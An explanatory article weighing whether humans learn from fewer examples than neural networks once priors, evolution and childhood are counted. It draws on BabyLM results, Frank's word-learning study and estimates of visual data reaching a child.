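# Are humans more sample-efficient learners than neural networks once evolution and childhood are counted?

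## What does it mean to learn from few examples?

Sample efficiency measures how few examples, or how little interaction with its surroundings, a person, animal or machine needs to reach a given level of skill. The best-known comparison is between a child and an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A three-year-old who sees one zebra at the zoo and hears the word can usually name the next zebra in a picture book. Many image-recognition networks of the 2010s learned from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories, or roughly a thousand per category.

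Comparisons like this have persuaded many people that humans learn from far less data than networks do. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that humans are between thousands and millions of times more sample-efficient than current models. The standard reply is that the child arrives already trained. Before she saw the zebra, she had spent three years looking at animals and toys and hearing people name them, with a brain that evolution had shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while the network started with random numbers. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) applies this reply to language, attributing the difference in data between a child and a language model to how much prior knowledge each starts with.

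### Start, target and unit

Both accounts of the zebra can be true because their counts start at different moments. A prior (or inductive bias) is whatever a learner brings to a task before seeing the task's data, and it makes some conclusions easier to reach than others. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet showed that counting examples is badly misleading if the prior is ignored. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on what its designers had built in by hand. It hardly learned at all, so by number of examples it would rank as the best chess learner in history. Chollet's opposite extreme is a lookup table that stores a good response for every situation. With unlimited data, such a table can master any video game, but it is useless for the next one. He therefore proposed measuring how efficiently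 a system acquires skills relative to its priors, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks.

The number of examples a learner needs also depends on the task. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, gave one language model extra training on 30 specialised tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, using training sets of 50 to 5,000 examples. The model reached human-level accuracy with a few dozen examples on some tasks but needed thousands on others. Its accuracy before the extra training did not reliably predict how quickly it improved.

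Which of two learners needs fewer examples can depend on how accurate they have to be. In *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models that periodically reprocessed the text they had just received. These models predicted worse than an ordinary model when given little text, but better when given more. On unfamiliar computer code, the best of them matched the ordinary model's accuracy with less than half as much text.

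The comparison also depends on whether learning is measured in time or in games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing machines, says AlphaZero learned much faster than human champions because it needed days where they need years. That is true in calendar time, but humans need far fewer games. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) put AlphaZero's practice at 140 million games of Go, while a professional who finished ten games a day for forty years would play about 146,000.

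### One rule among a million

A prior can reduce the number of examples a learner needs without changing how it learns from each one. Suppose a learner must find the one correct rule among 2²⁰ (1,048,576) candidates, and each example eliminates half of those remaining. After ten examples 1,024 candidates remain, and after twenty only the correct rule does. If the learner's prior had already narrowed the candidates to 8, three examples would be enough. Both learners use the same procedure, striking out every rule that an example contradicts, and differ only in how many candidates they start with. Someone who knew only the two totals, 20 and 3, might wrongly conclude that the second learner's method was nearly seven times better.

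In general a learner with M equally likely candidates needs log₂ M such examples, so the prior in the puzzle was worth 17 of them. Real priors seldom exclude rules outright. They give some more weight than others, and Bayes' rule describes how the weights change:

P(rule | example) ∝ P(example | rule) × P(rule)

The middle term is the probability of the example if the rule is correct. The last term is the prior, which *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) describes as the agent's beliefs before the new observation. A rule that has a high prior needs only a little evidence to become the most probable.

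The same work points out that the puzzle assumes every example is informative. Children often make their own examples informative by poking things, dropping them and asking questions, which produces observations that distinguish between rival hypotheses. A learner who can't choose examples may learn much less from each one. If each example eliminated only a tenth of the remaining rules on average, finding the right rule among 2²⁰ would take about 132 examples, and finding it among 8 would take about 20. A learner who needs 20 examples could therefore have no useful prior and excellent data, or a strong prior and poor data.

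A prior can also be wrong. If the correct rule is missing from the list of 8, no number of examples will find it.

### How engineers train a network

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and training changes them in small steps to reduce the network's errors. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters. Language models process text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than a word. The first and largest phase of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. Engineers may then fine-tune the model, adjusting the same parameters further on a narrower task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

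In-context learning means placing instructions or examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives, and having the model continue from there. Prompts for GPT-3 typically contained between 10 and 100 examples. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the model's parameters do not change. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), researchers had long treated learning from a few examples as an important part of human intelligence, and had cited the failures of earlier machines as evidence that people rely on rapid model-building from prior knowledge. Language models' success at learning from a few examples undermined that argument.

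In reinforcement learning, the learner generates its own data by acting. A reward function scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The natural unit of data is therefore a move, a game or an hour of play. *Learning to Play* describes current methods as still needing a very large number of samples for each new task.

Counting examples is harder when the learner also gets instructions, because one sentence can replace many demonstrations. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021) compared ordinary fine-tuning with a version that also described the task in words. The description helped on almost every task, and on average it helped as much as hundreds of extra training examples. People in experiments nearly always get instructions, so a fair comparison has to give the machine the same ones or withhold them from both.

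*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) describes an experiment that resembles the puzzle of the 2²⁰ rules. It compares two networks of identical design, each with 124 million parameters. The researchers pretrained one on English text without numerals or mathematical symbols and left the other at its random starting values. Both then trained on 10,000 short sums such as 4+9−8+8=13. These sums excluded the number zero, although the digit 0 could appear at the end of answers such as 10. The researchers then mixed in problems that did involve zero, varying how many from 1 to 1,024.

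With no problems involving zero in training, neither network could solve them. With 64 of them, the pretrained network solved over 60% of the test problems, and with 1,024 it solved over 90%. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer examples of zero to reach the same accuracy as its twin, which had not been pretrained. Both had the same arithmetic training, so the difference came from the starting point. But the pretraining ran for 98,000 steps of 480 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 48 billion tokens, counting any repeats.

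### Total and marginal cost

Those 48 billion tokens count if we measure all the data a learner has used since it began, but not if we measure only the extra data it needs to learn one more skill.

Brown and colleagues listed poor sample efficiency in pretraining among GPT-3's limitations, because the model had processed far more text than a person meets in a lifetime. In the same passage they called it a step towards human efficiency at the moment of use. Online commentators soon argued over whether to judge the model by all the data it was trained on or by how easily it picked up a new task. One held that GPT-3 used data extremely inefficiently overall but could pick up a new text task about as easily as a person could. Another replied that even the comparison of total data was unfair to the machine, because the human total left out everything a person sees and hears. A third objected that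 anyone who adds sights and sounds to the human's data must also count walking, handling objects and the many other skills learned from that data. In every later version of the comparison, too, counting more experience requires counting more abilities.

Results from Hernandez and colleagues let us compare the data needed to learn one new skill with the total including pretraining. They pretrained a network of 40 million parameters on 24 billion characters of ordinary text, then fine-tuned it on 300,000 characters of the programming language Python. A network of the same size without pretraining would have needed about a thousand times as much Python, or 300 million characters, to predict code equally well. But the pretraining text was eighty times as long as that, so learning Python alone took far more data with pretraining than without it. Pretraining would reduce the total only if the same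 network went on to learn more than about eighty skills with similar savings. Similarly, whether a childhood looks like a lot of data or a little depends on how many skills draw on it.

Pretraining also hurt performance in some of their experiments. When Python was plentiful, small pretrained networks ended up worse than networks trained on Python from scratch, and did not catch up even with ten or a hundred times more data than a fresh network needed. This is a milder version of the problem with the wrong list of 8 rules.

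Patel denies that models learn efficiently even when we count only what each new skill requires. He argues that an educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, whereas AI companies hire hundreds of experts to produce training material for each skill. But companies spend this much to get dependable commercial performance, and a model may need far less to become competent. Lee and colleagues, writing in November 2026, take the middle position that language models learn far more efficiently from their prompts than in pretraining, but still substantially less efficiently than humans.

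For some learners, the amount of prior training depends on which data is counted. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained a network on 150 billion tokens of computer-generated sequences that contained no human language. They then fixed its parameters and fed it Wikipedia articles, and its predictions improved steadily as the text went on. The network had no prior training on language, but it had trained on more data in total than most networks of its size would have had a decade ago.

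### Three timescales

A person's learning also has phases of very different lengths. Evolution shaped the genome over hundreds of millions of years. Children learn about objects, people and language over a decade or two. Learning a particular task may then take a minute, for a new word, or some months, for a difficult game. Each phase has more than one possible counterpart in machine learning.

| Human timescale | What it supplies | Candidate matches in a machine |
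|---|---|---|
| Evolution | A genome that guides the growth of the brain | The engineers' design choices, or pretraining |
| Childhood | General knowledge and a first language | Pretraining |
| The task at hand | One new word, game or skill | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on that task, or in-context learning |

The argument for matching evolution with pretraining is that each is a long, resource-intensive outer loop that produces a fast learner, whose own learning is the inner loop. Patel instead matches evolution with the design choices behind a network. He thinks the genome is far too small to hold the equivalent of a trained network's parameters, and suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the rules that score a learner's errors. The essay *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent* compares the human and language-model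 sequences, whose phases do not match in size. In humans, evolution is the longest phase but produces a compact genome, and the much shorter phase of individual experience fills in most of the detail. In a language model, the design fits into kilobytes of code, and the long phase of pretraining produces the hundreds of billions of parameters.

How much data we count toward the child's learning about zebras depends on whether we match pretraining to evolution or to childhood. If pretraining stands for evolution, a pretrained network is equivalent to a newborn, and the child's three years of experience, about 13,000 waking hours, count as her training data along with the single zebra. If pretraining stands for childhood, those hours should be compared with the network's pretraining data, and evolution is a head start that the network never had.

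Chollet would divide the head start that evolution gives humans into knowledge and learning strategies. He thinks a fair test should equalise human and machine in innate knowledge, such as the expectation that objects persist when out of sight. But he counts innate learning strategies as part of the ability being tested, so on his view evolution gives humans an unfair advantage only to the extent that it supplies knowledge.

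## How much more language does a model need than a child?

Researchers have better counts of how much children and models take in when learning language than when learning any other skill. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) estimates that a child hears 100,000 to a million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by age three. The 42 children in his transcripts heard an average of about 1,537 words an hour. At twelve waking hours a day, that is roughly 560,000 words a month, or 20 million by age three. For older children, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, rely on an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, or less than 100 million by age 13.

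Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, extends the count to adulthood and includes reading. He gets about 200 million tokens at 2,000 words an hour, which is consistent with 16 waking hours a day for 18 years. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Companies seldom publish this figure for current models, so the top of that range is an outsider's estimate.

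| Human count | Ratio if the model had 10 trillion tokens | Ratio if it had 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million (average child at 3) | 500,000 | 5 million |
| 100 million (upper bound at 13) | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 200 million (Patel's adult) | 50,000 | 500,000 |

A ratio of fifty thousand therefore comes from comparing an adult with a model at the low end of Patel's range. A ratio of a million comes from comparing a 13-year-old with a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, or an adult with one trained on 200 trillion. Each word in the table also counts as one token. In Frank's transcripts of conversations with children, 24 million words came to about 47 million tokens, so converting the human's words to tokens could nearly halve every ratio.

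The amount of text used to train models has also grown. Meta trained Llama 2, released in 2023, on 2 trillion tokens, or 20,000 times the 13-year-old's total. Children's input did not shrink over that time, so the ratio partly reflects how much text companies chose to use.

### Two learners with different skills

A fully trained leading model can answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which no adult can do, and it predicts the next word of an unfamiliar web page more accurately than people do. Patel himself points out that a human life is too short for such broad training. Some of the model's data therefore goes toward knowledge that a child never acquires, but dividing the model's total by the child's treats all of it as needed for learning a language. The child also learns to pronounce words and to judge when to speak, which predicting text does not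 teach.

A fairer comparison trains the model on about as many words as a child hears and then tests it. Researchers have done this every year since 2023 in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train the best language model on a small amount of text. Teams in the larger category may use 100 million words, roughly the most a child hears by adolescence. The smaller category allows 10 million, which Warstadt and colleagues equate with the first two to five years of life. The organisers supply a collection of text, more than half of it transcribed or scripted speech. In the first year, film subtitles made up nearly a third of the collection and speech addressed to children only 5%. The organisers raised the share of child-directed speech to 29% in the second year. Since then, teams have also been allowed to use their own text.

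The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of sentence pairs that differ in one point, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Other tests cover everyday knowledge and reading comprehension, the latter usually after some fine-tuning.

The organisers described the second round in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) and the third in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). For the fourth, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the public leaderboard of the 10-million-word category on 8 September 2026, when the team's own entry was in first place. The tests changed between rounds, so only the first two rows of the table below are comparable.

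| Round | Leading text-only models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT in both categories | BLiMP: 85% with 100 million words, 80% with 10 million |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT in both categories | BLiMP: 86.1% with 100 million words, 81.2% with 10 million |
| 2025 | Simple Diffusion (100 million words), AMLM-Hard-Decay (10 million) | Average on language tests: 58.4 and 58.3 |
| 2026 | Qiushi Engine's "Principle-guided" model (10 million words) | Average over nine measures: 42.25 |

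The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was trained on 20,000 times as much text as ELC-BERT, yet it scored 84% on BLiMP, a point below ELC-BERT's 2023 result. People score about 89%. But the organisers had removed every test item containing a word that appeared fewer than twice in the 10-million-word collection, so Llama 2 got no credit for its larger vocabulary. Llama 2 also did clearly better on reading comprehension, 84% to 78%, even though ELC-BERT was fine-tuned for each task and Llama 2 was given only a prompt.

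### Reading the same words many times

In the first two rounds, the word limit applied only to the size of the text, and teams could train a model on it as many times as they liked. One strong 2024 entry did best with 72 passes through the text. Mueller and colleagues found that scores that year rose with the amount of computation, so some of the apparent efficiency came from repetition.

The organisers therefore capped total training from 2025 at ten passes through the full word allowance, or a billion words in the 100-million-word category. They also retrained GPT-BERT, the previous winner, under the new rule. It averaged up to 63.0 on the language tests, and no new entry in the 100-million-word category matched it. In the smaller category, the winner beat the retrained GPT-BERT by one point. Charpentier and colleagues no longer found a strong link between computation and score in either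 category.

The ten models that Yang and colleagues compared in September 2026 scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, while GPT-BERT had reached 81% in 2024 with the same 10 million words. The cap of ten passes through the training data probably explains much of that difference. Even ten passes may be too many for a fair comparison with children. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object that a child hears each sentence only once. The organisers had argued that people remember what they hear and can learn from the memory later, but Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers gave no justification for equating this with repeated training.

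Some entries also drew on far more text than their word counts included. Several teams in 2024 used GPT-4 to write stories or paraphrases in simple language, then trained their models on them. The word limit covered what GPT-4 wrote, but not the text GPT-4 had been trained on.

### What helped and what did not

The best entries changed the network's design or its training task. In ELC-BERT, each layer receives a combination of the outputs of all earlier layers. GPT-BERT is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. Shifting the fill-in predictions by one position lets a single network do both, and a mix of seven parts filling in to one part next-word prediction worked well. The 2025 winner in the small category adjusts which words are hidden, favouring those that are hardest for the model to predict.

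Mueller and colleagues estimated how each kind of change related to the scores of the 2024 entries. A new training exercise was associated with a gain of 4.5 points, newly assembled training text with 4.8, and a new network design with 3.5. The estimates are based on 64 models whose makers chose their own methods, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

The most popular approach in both 2024 and 2025 was to imitate schooling by ordering the text from easy to hard, but it seldom helped. In 2024 it was associated with scores 3.6 points lower, a difference just short of statistical significance. Building in assumptions drawn from linguistics was associated with scores 7.3 points lower, which suggests that those assumptions steered the models wrongly. No entry that added pictures or feedback from a larger "teacher" model beat the best text-only models. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes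 Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced that the separate categories for such entries would close.

An AI system, Qiushi Engine of Zhejiang University, carried out the research behind the 2026 leader by itself. The system condensed passages to fit more text within the limit. It also hid more of the words near the one the model had to predict, so the model had to use information from earlier in the passage. The final version scored 0.45 points above the best entry from any other team. After four years of competition, then, improvements under the limit have become small.

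### Grammar comes before knowledge

Most of what these models learn about grammar comes from the first 10 million words. GPT-BERT gained only five points on BLiMP, a grammar test, from ten times as much text. Models learn about the world much more slowly. EWoK tests elementary facts about objects, people and space by having a model choose which of two continuations fits a situation. In 2024, most models trained on up to 100 million words scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best reached 58.4%. The leading 10-million-word models of 2026 scored between 36 and 41 on a test of everyday physical actions, where guessing would score 37.5. Much of the extra text used to train large models must therefore go toward teaching them facts that children pick up partly by looking and touching.

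The small models also lack the ability to learn from a few examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to use prompts instead of fine-tuning in the 2025 tests, but found that 100 million words were too few for this to work reliably. They cite earlier research in which the internal mechanism for this kind of learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 12 to 25 times Patel's count for an entire youth.

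BLiMP may make the models' grammar look better than it is. Bazin and colleagues compared results from nine sets of experiments and found no model trained on 100 million words or fewer that consistently reached human level on any test of grammar. Models did worst on rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who moved the first would produce "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Models with GPT-2's design (OpenAI's 2019 language model) hardly beat chance on question formation after 10 million words, and did no better after 50 million. According to Bazin and colleagues, by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

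Evidence is mixed on whether speech addressed to children is especially useful to networks, as it might be if they learned language the way children do. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia, but in another experiment, models trained on the more child-like collection did better. Bazin and colleagues infer that children and networks learn by different computations. An equally good explanation for the matching scores is that BLiMP covers basic constructions found in nearly any English text, so the source hardly matters.

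### One family's conversations

The BabyLM collection is a mixture that no single child would hear. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on conversations that individual children took part in. The transcripts came from video recorded at home, from the children's point of view, in 20 English-speaking families when the children were 6 to 36 months old. Each family contributed between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens, for a total of 2.8 million. The researchers trained a separate model on each family's transcripts, others on mixtures of several families, and one on everything. They repeated this with four networks, two sizes each of GPT-2 and GPT-BERT.

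More data helped with grammar. On a BLiMP-like test restricted to words that children know, the larger GPT-2 averaged 55% when trained on one family's data and 67% when trained on all the families' data, where guessing would score 50%. Its scores on judging which words are similar in meaning also improved, but remained low. On tests of world knowledge and of whether a new kind of animal inherits the properties of its category, it stayed between 50% and 51%. With the total held at about 725,000 tokens, training on a mix of several families' data was not consistently better than training on the largest family's data alone.

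These amounts are small even for a child. By Frank's average, the largest family's transcript holds little more than a month of listening, and the whole collection about five months. So we can't infer from the chance-level scores what a model would learn from a full childhood of speech. To test larger amounts, Feng and colleagues used up to 200 million words of imaginary conversations between children and caregivers, written by GPT-4. Scores for meaning and world knowledge rose faster on this material than on the real transcripts, but like the GPT-4 stories in BabyLM, it was written by a model trained on far more text than a child hears.

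Some families' talk also made better training data than others', and not only because there was more of it. Model performance was also associated with the distribution of words and how adults and children took turns, which are broadly the features that developmental psychologists associate with good input for children. The probabilities that the models gave to individual words were related to the ages at which children learned to say them. Some of what makes a word easy for children to learn may therefore also make it easy for models, even though models need far more examples.

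### Children's learning accelerates

Frank's study, published in August 2026, finds that a child's rate of learning rises steeply with age, whereas all the ratios so far are based on a constant rate. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a handful of times at the zoo.

Frank analysed records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months from five datasets, three in American English and one each in Norwegian and Japanese. At least three times, each child's parents had filled in a standard checklist of the words their child said, so he could follow the growth of each child's vocabulary word by word.

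Earlier researchers had compared word learning to filling buckets. Each word is a bucket, each time the child hears it a drop falls in, and the child knows the word when the bucket is full. In a pure accumulator every drop is the same size. In Frank's accelerating accumulator the drops grow as the child gets older. If P is the probability that a child says a given word at age t in months, the model can be written as:

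P / (1 − P) = H × e^(ξ − δ) × (t / 18)^κ

The left side is the odds that the child says the word. H is the number of waking hours in a month, ξ (xi) is the child's baseline efficiency and δ (delta) is the word's difficulty. The exponent κ (kappa) measures acceleration. Children hear speech at a roughly steady rate, so if κ is 1, the odds grow in proportion to both age and the amount of speech heard. If κ is above 1, the same amount of speech has more effect when the child is older.

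Frank's estimates of κ ran from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. If a child has a 25% chance of saying a word at 20 months, the chance two months later would be 27% with κ at 1 and 50% with κ at 11.5, the value for the largest American dataset.

The accelerating model fitted all five datasets better than three simpler versions, including one without acceleration. The pure accumulator gave ages from 5 months to 21 years for when children learn the checklist words, although the children in the data were all under about three. Frank also tested predictions for 371 Norwegian children whose parents had completed at least six checklists. Allowing for acceleration improved the prediction of the next checklist from five earlier ones for 92% of the children.

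Frank then trained networks with GPT-2's design and 124 million parameters on 24 million words of conversations with children, about what a three-year-old has heard. For each checklist word, he tracked how the model's predictions improved with training and expressed the speed of improvement in the same units as κ. The values clustered around 1, which means learning did not accelerate. Because this training involved repeated passes through the same text, he also trained 180 separate models on amounts from half a million to 24 million words, and again found no acceleration. The children's exponents remained far higher when he applied the models' curve-fitting procedure to the children's records, so the method of measurement does not explain the difference.

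In the models, each doubling of the text removed about a fifth of the prediction error that more text could still remove. That share stayed constant for the models, but the corresponding share for children rose as they grew.

These results support one part of the standard reply to the zebra example. Young children learn words slowly, and the ability to learn a word from a few examples develops during childhood, so childhood should be counted. But similar words did not produce the same speed-up in GPT-2, so something other than the words must explain the difference.

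Frank suggests two explanations. One is maturation. Memory improves over the first three years, and children recognise words faster, so they get more out of each sentence. The other is learning to learn. A child who already knows "cup" can guess that an unfamiliar word refers to the other object on the table, and one who knows some grammar can use the rest of the sentence to work out what a new verb means. Changes in the amount or order of the speech children hear are unlikely causes. In four sets of recordings, the number of words children heard per hour hardly changed with age, and parents do not usually tune their language closely to a child's level. Richer interaction between parent and child could still play a part.

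The size of the exponent depends on when learning is assumed to start and how it is measured. Frank's formula measures age from birth. If children began collecting evidence about words only at eight months, his exponent of 11.5 would correspond to about 7 for a child of 20 months, still far above the models' value. The checklists record which words parents report their child can say, so improvements in speaking ability also count as faster word learning, whereas the models never had to pronounce anything. Frank acknowledges that he relies on parents' reports and that his evidence comes from how well the equations fit, rather than from an experiment that changed the children's experience.

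The comparison also covers only small networks trained on at most 24 million words. Larger models can use a new word after seeing it in a prompt, but Frank notes that this ability, called in-context learning, typically appears only after training on far more text than a child receives. He also cites work suggesting that meta-learning, which trains a network on many short learning tasks, can produce rapid word learning where ordinary pretraining may not.

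## Does counting everything a child sees and hears close the gap?

Comparing words with words leaves out nearly everything a child perceives. In March 2024 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that counting vision reverses the comparison. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* gives his totals, which come from this calculation:

2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes a second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds an hour ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

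The fibres belong to the two optic nerves, which carry signals from the eyes to the brain, and 16,000 hours is roughly how long a four-year-old has been awake. The result is 1,150 terabytes. A large language model of the time trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which take up 20 terabytes at two bytes each. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much, yet by this count the four-year-old has taken in 57 times as much data. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world.

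### Correcting the estimate

LeCun's figure of 10 bytes a second for each optic nerve fibre is too high. Koch, McLean and colleagues recorded from the retinas of guinea pigs and estimated, in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. That is 10 bits for each of its million fibres, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so a reasonable guess is that the second eye adds a fifth to the information instead of doubling it. These changes reduce the estimate for both eyes from 160 million bits a second to 12 million.

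The text side needs correcting too. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model, on about 40 trillion tokens, four times LeCun's figure. On the other hand, two bytes is the space a token occupies, and it holds less information than that. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, a figure used by Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. A token of four characters therefore carries about 4 bits, not 16. For a 12-year-old who has been awake for 200 million seconds, the totals are:

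Vision: 12 million bits × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

Text: 40 trillion tokens × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits

The child's eyes have supplied 15 times as much data as the text, or about four times as much if each token is counted at its full storage size.

LeCun has lowered his estimate of how much data a child takes in. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that each fibre carries about one byte a second, which gives a four-year-old roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that he puts all the text on the internet at about the same amount. These figures reduce the child's 57-fold lead to a rough tie.

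### From sensations to tokens

Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person's entire sensory input up to adulthood is tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far less than a leading model's training text. But at 4 bits a token, the corrected estimate for vision alone is 600 trillion tokens by age 12. That is 6,000 times Patel's figure if he means 100 billion, and 60,000 times if he means 10 billion, even though his figure covers six more years.

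Nothing about the eye determines how many tokens should count as one glance, and estimates vary widely. Patel doesn't explain his conversion, but a hundred billion tokens over 18 years of 16-hour days is about 260 a second. A common type of image network cuts a small picture into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and treats each patch as a token, so Patel's number is close to showing such a network one or two small pictures a second. The estimate from the optic nerve works out at 3 million tokens a second. An online discussion, *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on*, includes an even higher estimate of nearly 32,000 trillion tokens by age 30, though one participant objected that most visual data never leaves the retina.

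Redundancy makes the counts even harder to interpret. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for a minute receives 720 million bits by the corrected estimate, but she learns almost nothing after the first second. The retina removes some repetition before it sends its signals, but it can't remove the repetition between one day's view of the wall and the next. The text figure of one bit per character already excludes whatever a reader could have guessed. If we compressed a childhood of vision as thoroughly, the ratio might fall far below 15.

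Even perfect compression of what a child sees and hears would not isolate the part that is useful for learning. Television static cannot be compressed, yet it contains nothing to learn. LeCun gives the example of a camera panning across a room. No viewer could predict the texture of the carpet, so the texture counts as information, but it does not help the viewer understand rooms. Compression also removes repetition, which can be useful, since a child learns that things fall by seeing many things fall. Fridman, LeCun's interviewer, objected that language is already highly compressed and may hold more knowledge per byte than vision, and counting bits does not show whether he is right.

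### Ten bits a second

Estimates of the flow of visual information also depend on where we measure it. According to Zheng and Meister, the colour-detecting cones of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second, while the optic nerve carries at most 100 million. *The restless brain* gives much lower figures, with a million bits a second leaving the retina and 10,000 reaching the layer of the visual cortex where the signals arrive.

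Zheng and Meister focus on the rate at which people process information when they act. An expert typist copying English produces two words a second, or 10 bits a second at five characters a word and one bit a character. Finger speed might be what limits typing, so they also looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record-holder memorised one in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Most of their other examples, from card memorisation to video games, fall between 5 and 50 bits a second. Someone who absorbed 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

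The table multiplies each rate by 12 years of waking life and divides by the 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits of text.

| Where the flow is measured | Bits a second | Child's total compared with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 billion | 2,000 times as much |
| Optic nerve, upper limit (Zheng and Meister) | 100 million | 125 times as much |
| Both eyes, allowing for overlap (from Koch and colleagues) | 12 million | 15 times as much |
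| Leaving the retina (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | about the same |
| Arriving in the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | one eightieth |
| Behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | one eighty-thousandth |

Whether children appear to have more data than language models depends on the row chosen. A row near the top suggests they have more. The last row suggests they have less, but it compares a person's performance with a model's reading. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10 bits include only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a person presses, but not how hard they press it. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks.

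The brain might also learn unconsciously from the rest of what reaches the eyes. Zheng and Meister doubt that it learns much this way, and they point to kittens that researchers raised among vertical stripes. The edges the kittens saw had orientations within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. If the kittens' brains adapted perfectly, they learned log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Other overall properties of natural scenes, such as the mix of colours, are nearly as simple and much the same across the visual field, so the brain need not learn them separately for each part.

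The kittens show that an animal may learn very little from a huge amount of input. They are weaker evidence about children, who also learn to recognise faces and to judge whether a stack of blocks will topple. This knowledge is far more detailed than a range of angles, and Zheng and Meister do not measure how much of it comes from watching.

### When a sense is missing

Patel responds to the sensory count by arguing that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so the billions of sensory tokens can't be what makes humans smart. LeCun's total counts only visual data, which a child born without any sight never receives. If those petabytes explained how children learn language from so few words, blind children should struggle badly with it.

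Studies of blind people's language mostly support Patel. Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, used parents' reports to compare the first words of blind, deaf, and sighted and hearing children. Children under two already said some words for things they could not perceive, though they were less likely to say these than words for things they could perceive. *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* recounts a claim from 1951 that blind people's thinking is blurred because they use visual words with no experience behind them. Later studies weakened that claim, including one in which blind and sighted children did equally well on a word-association test.

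However, a blind child still has plenty of evidence about the physical world. She hears a ball bounce, feels that it is round and finds it again where she left it. Because sight, hearing and touch often provide the same information, losing one sense can remove most of the data a child receives and still leave her able to learn most of the same facts. Blindness is therefore good evidence that children can do without an enormous volume of visual data, but not that they could do without experience of objects.

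Comparing deaf children who have a language from birth with those who don't lets us separate the effects of language from those of sound. According to *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals*, about 5% of deaf children are born into deaf families who sign, and these children acquire language from birth in the typical way. Deaf children whose hearing families don't sign may go without a full language for years. This deprivation harms their emotional, linguistic and cognitive development, and in people who learn a first language very late, the left half of the brain does not seem to dominate language processing as it usually does. The comparison is imperfect because deaf children in signing families also tend to have fewer other medical conditions.

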